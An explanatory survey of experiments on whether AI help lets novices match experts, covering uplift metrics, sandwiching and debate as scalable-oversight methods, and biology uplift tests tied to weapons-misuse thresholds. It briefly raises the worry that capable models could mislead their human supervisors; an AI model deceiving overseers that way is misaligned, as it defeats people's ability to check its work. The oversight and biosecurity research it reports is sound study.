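# Forecasting whether AI assistance lets novices match experts on cognitive tasks

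## What does it mean for AI help to close the gap between novices and experts?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many specialist questions, and people with no training in a field can use them to attempt that field's work. Researchers, AI developers and economists try to forecast how much the models help. A forecaster chooses a task (such as reading a chest scan for cancer or working out why a virology experiment failed), a particular model and a kind of novice, then asks whether that novice, using the model, will do the task as well as an expert. A novice here is a person without training in the task's domain, whatever their general education.

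People who ask whether AI help closes the gap between novices and experts can mean quite different things. The expert may or may not have the model too, and the novice may keep the model or later lose access to it. A novice can also improve enormously and still perform far worse than the expert.

### Five conditions

A complete study would measure performance on the same task under five conditions. The novice alone has no AI model but can usually use a search engine and other online resources. The assisted novice also has the model. The expert alone and the assisted expert are trained specialists working in the same two setups. In the fifth condition, the model alone, researchers give the model the task with a fixed prompt and score its output directly.

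Which two of these to compare depends on the question. Comparing assisted novices with unassisted novices measures uplift, the difference that access to AI makes to a group's performance. Comparing assisted novices with unassisted experts shows whether they could stand in for specialists who work without AI. Comparing them with assisted experts shows whether training still improves performance when everyone has the model, and comparing them with the model alone shows whether the person improves or worsens the result.

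Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured four of the five, leaving out assisted experts. Ten people without a science or engineering background took the written and multiple-choice biology tests, alternating between questions with access to several leading 2025 models and questions with internet search only. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. On a molecular biology test from the same study, experts scored 32.5% and assisted novices 25.3%, although the best model working alone scored 49.2%. A forecaster who looked only at the model's score would have expected the assisted novices to beat the experts on that test.

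In older experiments, the AI was often weaker than the experts. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people with little expertise improved with an AI assistant but never reached its accuracy, while highly expert people were much more accurate than the assistant and gained nothing from it.

### Why a large uplift can leave most of the gap open

Take an invented test on which novices alone score 20%, assisted novices 50% and experts alone 60%. The gain is 30 percentage points. The accuracy ratio is 50 divided by 20, or 2.5. The odds ratio works with odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one: the novices go from 20 to 80 (0.25) to 50 to 50 (1), so the odds ratio is 4. None of these three figures involves the expert. The share of the gap closed does:

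$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{assisted novice} - \text{novice alone}}{\text{expert alone} - \text{novice alone}} = \frac{50 - 20}{60 - 20} = 75\%$$

Changing the invented scores a little shows how badly each figure can mislead by itself.

| Novice alone | Assisted novice | Expert alone | Gain (points) | Accuracy ratio | Odds ratio | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
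| 20% | 50% | 60% | 30 | 2.5 | 4 | 75% |
| 20% | 50% | 95% | 30 | 2.5 | 4 | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 60% | 3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 5% |
| 58% | 59.5% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 75% |

In the second row, the novices improve exactly as much as in the first, but most of the gap stays open because the experts are better than those in the first row. In the third, the novices still get 19 out of 20 questions wrong even though AI multiplies their accuracy by 2.5. In the last row, AI closes 75% of the gap, but this is a gain of only 1.5 points because experts barely outscore unaided novices on that test.

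Readers also mistake odds ratios for accuracy ratios. The biology study's abstract describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate" overall, but that figure is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, repeats the error in a table that lists the result as a "4.16× accuracy uplift". The same column has ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 from a trial of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A reader could easily rank the studies by these numbers, but there is no good reason to think the ranking would be meaningful.

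The share of the gap closed is probably the best single figure for this subject, but it is only as reliable as the expert baseline, meaning the specialists' measured performance. If the experts in the first row had been tired and scored 50%, the novices would have closed the whole gap without getting one more answer right. On the VCT, the scores that Zhang and colleagues report give a share of about 132%. Their experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the paper describes the novices as having ample time, so extra time may explain some of the novices' lead.

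Machine-learning researchers use the same ratio when they train a strong model on answers supplied by a weaker one. They call it "performance gap recovered", a definition that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits to Burns and colleagues in 2023. A value of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two problems with the ratio also apply to comparisons of novices and experts. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid when the weak model already beats the supposed ceiling, which here would mean a test on which novices outscore experts even without AI. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that when the gap is small, ordinary noise in the test scores can swing the result.

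### Measuring uplift with a randomised trial

The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers give a randomly chosen subset of participants access to the AI model and set everyone the same task. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else. If their scores differ by more than chance would explain, access to the AI is the likely cause. A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to the model without human participants.

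*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word "uplift" because it presumes an improvement, and prefers the neutral "treatment effect". The objection is fair, since access to AI can leave people no better off, or worse off. As used here, uplift can be zero or negative.

A trial measures the effect of *access* to AI, which differs somewhat from the effect of using it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, had 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it, and gave a randomly chosen group of them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Of the people with the assistant, 84% used it. Of the people without it, an estimated 13% seem to have used some AI anyway, against instructions. Both the non-use and the unauthorized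 use make the measured effect smaller than the effect of using AI compared with having none.

Randomisation also helps with only half of the share of the gap closed, which is novices' gain from AI divided by the initial gap between novices and experts. An experiment can measure the gain by randomly assigning who gets a chatbot. But researchers can't randomly assign people to spend ten years in a virology laboratory, so the initial gap always comes from comparing different people, who may also have worked under different rules.

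### Matching an expert and becoming one

"AI lets novices match experts" can mean that novices with AI match experts without it, that they match experts who also have it, or that they become experts and keep the skill without AI. A result can support one of these claims and be evidence against another.

The Argentine experiment includes the conditions missing from the biology study, but it is only an analogy because it compared people with less and more education, not novices and experts, and the task needed no specialist knowledge. Without AI, the more educated group led by 0.548 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread). AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations. By the formula above, they closed 227% of the gap, scoring well above the more educated group working without AI. But AI also raised the more educated group's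 scores, by 0.834. When both groups had AI, the less educated group still trailed by 0.139, so Cruces and colleagues report that AI closed about three-quarters of the gap. Both figures are correct, but the second is the relevant one for someone choosing between two job applicants who will each have an AI assistant.

Whether novices keep any skill without the AI is a separate question, which *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested directly with 336 medical trainees in China. The trainees, all novices in radiology, were taught to judge from CT scans whether a lung nodule was cancerous. The AI was a specialised system, not a chatbot, that marks the nodule and estimates the probability of cancer. After a one-hour lecture, everyone attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases and then judged 30 new scans. Trainees were randomly assigned to have the AI during the workshop, while judging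 the new scans, both times or not at all.

Trainees who never had the AI classified 67.8% of the scans correctly. Those who had it only while judging scans scored 75.5%, a gain of 7.7 points in assisted performance. Those who had it only in the workshop, and then worked unaided, scored 71.0%, a gain of 3.2 points in skill they kept without the AI. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 6.3 points. Trainees who had the AI at both stages scored 81.3%, slightly below the AI alone, which classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly (83.3%). He and colleagues describe this group of trainees as approaching the range of experienced radiologists, but no radiologists took the test, so there is no way to calculate how much of the gap closed.

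In a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group had the AI for only the first 15 of 30 scans. On the last 15, that group scored 87.7%, while trainees who had worked unaided throughout scored 77.8%. Using the AI seems to have improved the trainees' own ability to read the scans.

Other studies have found the opposite effect. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%. After losing the tutor, these students did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had it. In the arithmetic and reading comprehension experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to AI also did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. In Argentina, participants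 answered follow-up questions without the assistant immediately after the task. Less educated participants who had just used it did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.171 standard deviations, but remained 0.200 behind their more educated counterparts.

The explanation from He and colleagues for the difference is that their trainees always had the scan in front of them and had to reach their own diagnosis, with prize money for the best, whereas a chatbot can give people a finished answer to copy. That seems plausible to me, and evidence from Argentina fits it too. People there did markedly better on the follow-up only when they had combined heavy use of the assistant with sustained effort of their own. But the explanation is not settled. The review cautions that a drop measured immediately after people lose the AI may partly reflect motivation, and there is little evidence on how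 long either kind of effect lasts. In any case, a gain of a few points in unaided accuracy after a lecture and a short workshop still leaves trainees far from being expert radiologists.

### Forecasts and the people who want them

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an outcome is before anyone knows the result. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that, by the end of 2027, a trial will find that novices with a commercial model score as high on the VCT as virologists with the same model. One outcome can't show that 70% was the right number, but over many such forecasts, about 70% of the events should happen. Checking this requires each forecast to define in advance what would count as the event happening.

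Employers and economists want these forecasts because much of the value of training depends on whether AI lets novices match experts. Cruces and colleagues report that economists disagree about this. David Autor has suggested that AI could let people with limited formal training do work that used to require a long education, while Daron Acemoglu expects more modest and uneven effects. An employer who hires less-trained people because they will have AI help needs to know how assisted novices compare with assisted experts. If those novices will eventually have to check the model's work, the employer also needs to know what they can do unaided.

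People who design human oversight of AI also want models to help non-experts judge work they couldn't judge alone. They study this in "sandwiching" experiments, where the model is more capable than its users but experts can still check the result.

AI developers want the forecasts for their misuse thresholds, the capability levels at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift for novices on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and that this finding contributed to the stricter safety designation of Claude Opus 4. The choice of comparison matters a great deal for such thresholds, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many thresholds refer to increased human capabilities or expert-level work without specifying whether the humans in the baseline have AI.

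## Did early experiments bear out the prediction that assisted non-experts could match experts?

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to practise supervising AI models that have more knowledge than their supervisors. Her running example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 was trained on far more medical writing than the people who answer health questions on Reddit have read, so it could probably give better advice than they do. But OpenAI had trained it only to continue text, so if someone typed in a list of symptoms, it might produce whatever a random internet user would have written next. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get the best advice it was capable of giving, and how they could tell when they had got it.

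Nobody can write a short formula for good medical advice, so training a model to give it depends on human judgement, and people may fail to recognise advice that is better than their own. Game-playing programs don't pose this problem, because a computer can determine whether a program won a game of Go.

### How sandwiching works

Cotra called her experiment sandwiching because the model could be better at the task than the non-experts but not as good as the experts. The non-experts try to get the model to do the task as well as possible. They can question it, retrain it, split the problem into pieces or have it explain itself in simpler terms, but they can't use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts judge how well they did. Cotra's examples include people who can't program supervising a model that writes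 code, and people fluent in only one of two languages supervising translation between them.

If models eventually outperform every human expert, nobody will be able to grade the models' work, and all supervisors will be in the non-experts' position. Running the experiment while experts still outperform the model lets researchers see where the supervisors went wrong before the mistakes do any damage.

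Cotra was hopeful, but she did not make a forecast in the strict sense, because she gave no date, probability or score that would count as success. She thought the more ambitious experiments might be impossible with the models of 2021, and she told one critic that nobody yet knew whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard. She was more definite about what success would mean. If a method let several groups of non-experts match experts on several tasks, without drawing on the experts' knowledge, she saw no particular reason for it to stop working once the model became slightly better than the best experts.

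### Why critics expected people to reward what looks good

The researcher John Wentworth argued that people who can't do a task often can't recognise a good result either, so a process that relies on their approval will tend to produce work that looks good to them, whether or not it is good. He expected the most impressive-looking projects to have avoided this problem instead of solving it.

Wentworth supported his view with a reference class, a set of similar past cases used to make a starting estimate. He considered business owners who need contracts but don't know the law, and so rely on lawyers who don't know what the business wants. Although people have faced this difficulty for centuries, Wentworth expected an owner with legal expertise to get a much better contract than one who depended on a lawyer. If novices with AI models are like business owners with lawyers, they will fall short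 of experts.

Cotra agreed that the experts had to stay out of the training entirely, and said she should have stressed this more. But she thought trying to solve the problem would help researchers find the ideas Wentworth considered missing. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, suggested that time could make up for expertise, since a business owner who studied the relevant law for a year might write as good a contract as one who already knew it. Nobody can spend a year on every question, so the hope is to divide the work among many helpers, human or AI. Cotra gave the example of choosing a house with the help of an army of clones, each of whom checks one feature of one neighbourhood and passes the result up. Wentworth observed that this assumes hard problems break into small separate pieces, and Cotra agreed that it does.

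Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, had other worries. Eliezer Yudkowsky liked that people who are hard to fool could check whether a method had protected people who are easy to fool. But he doubted that a success would carry over to far more capable systems, which might understand human psychology well enough to mislead anyone. He wanted researchers to list the conditions under which each experiment had succeeded. Evan Hubinger feared that researchers would spend most of their time on engineering specific to their chosen task, such as medicine, and would have preferred them to work directly on making models answer honestly. Cotra replied that working directly on honesty would lead people to correct mistakes they could already notice, and Hubinger said this point made him more convinced by her proposal.

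Charlie Steiner, a commenter, pointed out that the method needs experts whose judgement everyone accepts. It suits medical questions better than moral ones, where experts and non-experts can disagree without either being wrong.

Another commenter suggested two shortcuts that researchers later used. One was to create artificial non-experts by giving people who can do a task too little time, or by withholding some of the facts. The other was to test only whether people supervise better with a tool than without it. Both shortcuts make experiments much cheaper to run. But artificial non-experts are weaker evidence on whether novices can match experts, because they may lack only time or a document. Comparing people with and without a tool measures only how much the tool helps them.

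### The first test: a chatbot and two sets of questions

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simple version of Cotra's idea at the AI company Anthropic. They hired ten people through a data-labelling company, five for each of two tasks.

One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension based on short stories of about 5,000 words. Reading such a story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question. On each task, they answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the chatbot anything and restart the conversation whenever they suspected it had made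 something up.

The design was looser than Cotra's. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model were effective. Supervisors of a model that outperforms everyone would not get this feedback.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
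| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Share of the gap closed | 55% | 63% |

People with the chatbot beat the model alone by about 10 points on both tests and beat their own unaided scores by far more, but they did not match the experts. By the formula in the previous section, AI closed a little over half of the gap on each test. Combining participants' answers on each task, with more weight on the confident ones, raised the assisted scores to 78% on MMLU and 86% on QuALITY, still below the expert scores.

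Those expert figures are shaky, since no experts took part. The 90% for MMLU is the test creators' estimate of what a committee of specialists would score. The 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who read without a time limit, so an "expert" on that test is just someone who has had time to read the story. The unaided scores may also be lower than they would be in ordinary life, because participants working without the chatbot could not search the web. A search engine might have given them some of the measured gain.

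The researchers also left out one participant from each task. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, so they already had the knowledge the model was supposed to supply. Dropping them is defensible in a test of sandwiching, but it leaves only four people per task and removes the participants the chatbot was least likely to help.

Bowman and colleagues found some of the problems that Wentworth had predicted. On MMLU, the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy. Even when their combined answer carried the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they didn't know enough to object. This happened too rarely to cancel out the gain in accuracy, but it would matter a great deal where a confident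 mistake has serious consequences.

Participants developed sensible ways to work with an unreliable model. On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer choice in a separate conversation to check whether the model's responses were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation from the story and then looked for it in the text.

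### Debate as a way to help a weaker judge

A person who can't spot a model's mistakes might still benefit from a second model that points them out. Debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is based on this idea. In the simplest case, a question has two possible answers, and two models each argue for one before a judge who knows less than they do. Each model then attacks the other's case, and the judge picks an answer. In the full method, developers also train the debaters by rewarding the winner, so that the models become better at exposing each other's errors.

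Debate is supposed to simplify the judge's task. Suppose two debaters disagree about why a character in a long story left home. The judge only has to decide whether a particular passage supports one debater's claim, instead of reading the story and working out the reason. For this to work, true answers must be easier to defend than false ones when an opponent is looking for flaws. If a skilled debater can make a false answer equally convincing, the judge can only guess.

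Early experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write convincing arguments for a right answer and for a wrong one. The arguments did not help judges who had not read the full text choose between the answers. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments because debates normally include replies. Judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

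This evidence suggests that hearing both sides is not enough by itself. But people wrote the arguments in the single-turn experiment, so it tested debate as a format and can't show what models trained to win debates would achieve.

Later experiments were more favourable, but they compared debate with consultancy instead, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) used judges who could not read the text in question. The researchers assigned the adviser the right answer half of the time and the wrong one the other half, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that debate outperformed consultancy in these experiments, and that the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

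Doing better than people with a misleading adviser is a much lower bar than matching an expert, which here means someone who has read the text. A judge could gain a lot from debate and still do worse than that person. Consultancy is also an unrealistic baseline, because developers don't usually release models that argue for wrong answers half of the time. If a model is right on 75% of questions, a judge who accepts all its answers will score 75%, and debate has to improve on that to be worth using.

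A more realistic comparison is "open consultancy", in which the adviser argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried this with weaker AI models as the judges. According to Recchia and colleagues, debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy in overall accuracy in that study. Judges did better with debate when the stronger model's own answer was wrong, but worse when that answer was right.

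### When the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with human participants on subjects that most people know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In both experiments, the AI's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that the AI was right more often than not.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered one question from each subject, choosing between two options. They first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and answered again. The instructions included advice on cross-examining the model, based on what participants had done in the 2022 chatbot experiment. Accuracy rose from 55%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, to 71%. This was a substantial gain, but participants would have scored 75% if they had accepted the answer the model gave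 when asked directly.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned statistical tests showed no overall benefit. Participants who read the arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so the result is tentative and needs further study.

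In 72 of the transcribed conversations, the participant ended up right although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that catching contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

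The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. They read an answer and a supporting argument from OpenAI's GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. A randomly chosen half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%.

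Ten more people answered the same questions with web search and no AI, and they also scored 73%. Two of them scored about 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while another scored 50%. This result is a reason to distrust uplift figures from experiments that deny the unaided group a search engine. But the group was small and not randomly assigned, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-4's answers were worthless.

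Doing their own research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Participants expected the model to be right, and may have taken support for any part of its argument as support for its conclusion. The bias appeared even among people who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

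No experts took these tests, although specialists had checked the answers. If experts would have answered every question in the first experiment correctly, AI closed 16 points of the 45-point gap between novices and experts, or 36%. If experts would have scored 90%, it closed 46% of the gap. In the second experiment, people with GPT-4's answers did no better than people with web search alone, so AI closed almost none of the gap.

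Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data to see why people had beaten the model then but not in the team's own experiment. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the chatbot went beyond a single exchange. This suggests that they succeeded by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't, which is a simpler explanation than skilful questioning. People who do this can outscore both the model and their unaided selves, because each can answer some questions that the other can't.

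The conversation lengths are weak evidence for this explanation, since people probably talk longest about the questions they find hardest. The explanation also doesn't account for the gains on QuALITY, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. But it fits the 2025 result well, because participants who began with almost no knowledge of the subject had little to add to the model's knowledge, and they failed to beat it. If the explanation is right, the advantage seen in 2022 should shrink as models learn more of what people know.

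As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges overseeing a leading model did better with a special method than with open consultancy. Their own experiments used simple methods and models that were old by then, so more elaborate kinds of debate could still succeed.

### Missing a text and missing an education

The debate experiments with human judges, and half of the 2022 chatbot experiment, used people who had no access to a text or no time to read it. Such people lack only a limited set of facts, all in one document. They understand the question and the possible answers, they can follow any quotation they are shown, and half an hour of reading would make them "experts".

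Someone with no medical training who has to diagnose a patient may not understand the terms in the question or know which facts matter. If a model quotes a textbook, they can check that the quotation is accurate, but they may not know whether it applies to this patient, and half an hour of reading won't teach them enough to tell.

The difference may matter. Bowman and colleagues measured calibration error, the average distance between how confident people were and how often they were right. The chatbot reduced participants' error from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but doubled it from 6 to 12 on MMLU. This is probably because participants could search the story to check what the chatbot told them, but could do little with specialised exam questions except ask it again. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were just four people per task and the two tests were very different.

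A hidden text doesn't always make the task easier, though. Judges in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues lacked only a text, and the arguments still didn't help them. Unlike a judge who isn't allowed to see the story, a novice in law or surgery can also look things up.

The hidden-text experiments are best treated as evidence on whether people can use advice and quotations to settle a narrow factual dispute. Applying them to diagnosis or laboratory work requires assuming that disagreements in those fields also come down to points an outsider can check. Wentworth questioned a similar assumption in 2021, that hard problems break into small pieces, and none of these experiments tested it.

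### GPQA and the loss of the expert ceiling

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, gave researchers a way to avoid using artificial non-experts. They designed it so that specialists could answer the questions in their own field while skilled people from other fields failed, even with access to the web. The gap comes from training, which searching and extra reading time don't easily replace. GPQA therefore suited sandwiching, because researchers could give the outsiders an AI model and measure how much closer their performance came to the specialists'.

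But sandwiching needs a model that is weaker than the experts. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of the questions. The specialists originally scored far lower, so their scores are no longer the upper limit of performance on this test.

An outsider could now beat those specialists by copying the model's answers without understanding them. People with access to a model don't always benefit that much, as the 2026 biology study found. But when they do match the specialists on GPQA, that no longer shows they can supervise the model.

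Researchers can still use the answer key to see whether people catch the model's remaining mistakes. But at 96% accuracy the model makes only about four mistakes per hundred questions, and someone who accepts every answer will score 96%. The overall score could be almost the same whether a method of supervision is useless or excellent, so an experiment would need a great many questions or would have to focus on the ones the model gets wrong.

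Cotra had considered what to do once models outperformed every expert. One of her ideas was to give both ordinary people and specialists the best AI assistance available, then check whether the ordinary people could train a model as well as the specialists could. Forecasters would then use the assisted expert as their benchmark instead of the unaided one. Neither Bowman and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues compared novices with assisted experts. Cotra also suggested tasks whose right answers become known later, such as predicting share prices, so that researchers could score people's judgements against actual outcomes instead of relying on experts.

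## Do a model's own test scores predict what a novice can do with it?

The easiest way to forecast how well a novice will do with an AI model is to test the model alone. If the model outscores human experts, the forecaster predicts that a novice using it will too. Developers often publish such scores when they release a model, so the forecast takes little work.

A good argument for this rule is that a novice who copies each question into the chat window and hands in the reply should score about as well as the model, however little they know about the subject. To do much worse, they would have to reword the questions badly, leave out facts the model needs or reject right answers. The rule assumes that people seldom do these things. Researchers have checked this assumption with biology tests, medical scenarios and exam questions, and it holds much better for some tasks than for others.

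### What a virology score measures

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Some developers use only the 107 text-only questions because the other 172 need images.

Each question comes with four to ten statements. Whoever takes the test must select every true statement and no false ones, and there is no partial credit. If $S_i$ is the set of true statements in question $i$, $\hat{S}_i$ is the set selected and $N$ is the number of questions, the score is

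$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{S}_i = S_i\right]$$

The term after the sum equals 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

This scoring helps explain why expert virologists get only 22.2%, since someone can judge most statements correctly and still get most questions wrong. Suppose a virologist judges 78% of individual statements correctly, and mistakes on different statements are independent. On a question with six statements, the chance of judging all six correctly is 0.78 to the sixth power, or about 23%. Random guessing would get a question right about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

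Models were already outscoring experts in 2025. Zhang and colleagues cite a result from that year in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared Beam, a model that anyone can download, with 12 other open models. Beam scored 52% on the text-only VCT questions, where experts scored 21.1%. All 13 models outscored experts on two related tests. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with dangerous pathogens, the models scored between 48% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory knowledge, they scored between 43% and 59%, compared with 33% for experts.

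The simple rule predicts that a novice with any of these 13 models would beat the specialists on both tests, so it no longer helps a forecaster distinguish between the models.

The expert figures for the two related tests are also rougher than they look. Specialists answered only questions that matched their own expertise, so they did not take the same test as the models. The 31% and 33% levels are above the median specialist's score, but a model can pass them and still do worse than the best specialists.

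A model's score depends partly on how developers run the test. Reflection AI had to remove a dollar sign that some models copied from the answer template, because its software would otherwise have treated their answers as missing. Meta's model seemed to do best on text-only chemistry and biology questions when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that developers give a model before a conversation), according to the company's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Reflection AI also counted refusals on the VCT as wrong answers, although a novice could rephrase the question or switch to another model. These details can make a model look less capable than it would be when used by a patient novice. Reflection AI cautions that the VCT does not measure how much a model improves a user's laboratory work.

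### Fifty-seven novices and eight biology tests

The February 2026 biology study by Zhang and colleagues is the most direct test of the rule, because it has scores for novices, experts and models on some of the same tests. Its 57 participants reported little or no experience with complex biology experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and sociology, worked on the written and multiple-choice tests over two months. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the long technical tasks, usually one each.

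With AI, participants could use several leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, along with a Google tool that writes research reports. Without AI, they could search the web but had to avoid the search engine's AI summaries. They had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question, six hours for some of the written problems and 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour, they recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

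The odds ratio of 4.16 mentioned earlier covers all eight sets of tasks (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Although adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, assisted novices got more than four in five answers wrong.

On the VCT, novices closed about 132% of the gap to the experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test they closed even more, going from 10.4% to 41.3% while experts scored 31.0%:

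$$\frac{41.3 - 10.4}{31.0 - 10.4} = 150\%$$

Assisted novices outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the experts scored about 7 points higher. That result is surprising because the test covers more routine knowledge than the VCT does, and the best model alone comfortably beat the experts on it.

A forecaster might also want to predict the assisted novices' score. In four of the tests, the obvious guess that it would equal the model's score worked well for one test and badly for two.

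| Test | Assisted novices | Model alone | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | +0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | +6.7 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | −18.3 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | −23.9 |

LAB-Bench is a set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many fields. The novices' success on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence that people can improve on a model, because they attempted only 18 of its questions and 27.8% is about five right answers. A few participants also found questions from both tests posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early.

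Results on the technical tasks were more erratic. On one programming task, average scores rose from 16.7% without AI to 77.8% with it. On another task from the same set, everyone in both groups scored zero.

On Long-Form Virology, a six-part design exercise, AI did not improve scores. People without it averaged 58.2% and people with it 53.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because they had given every participant the published paper that the exercise was based on, so nobody had to search for it. One participant without AI said a model seemed less necessary here than on tasks that involved finding information.

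This result can't be compared with the models' own scores with much confidence. The participants' instructions left out a section worth three of the ten marks in the last part, so the researchers graded people on the other seven and models on all ten. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, which lowered the average score for models working alone. About 15 people attempted the exercise, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI.

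### How secure is the novices' lead over the virologists?

The novices had much more time per question than the experts. Novices without AI also had this extra time, but their scores hardly changed during the session, so extra time alone doesn't make up for missing expertise. Still, another hour might have helped a virologist far more than an English graduate, because a virologist knows what to look up.

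The lead is also small. On the VCT it is 5.5 percentage points, or about three of the 60 questions the novices worked on. Ten people produced nearly all of the data on the written tests. Some participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, which most novices don't have. Participants reported their own backgrounds, and one participant's notes on a LAB-Bench question mention past laboratory work.

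The ten people alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it, rather than being assigned AI at random. This usefully compares each person with themselves, but they could see which condition was coming next, and what they learned from a model might have helped them later when they worked alone. They also knew when they had AI. They were paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat and perhaps little reason to keep trying when a question without AI looked hopeless. The 47 people who took the technical tasks were assigned their condition at random.

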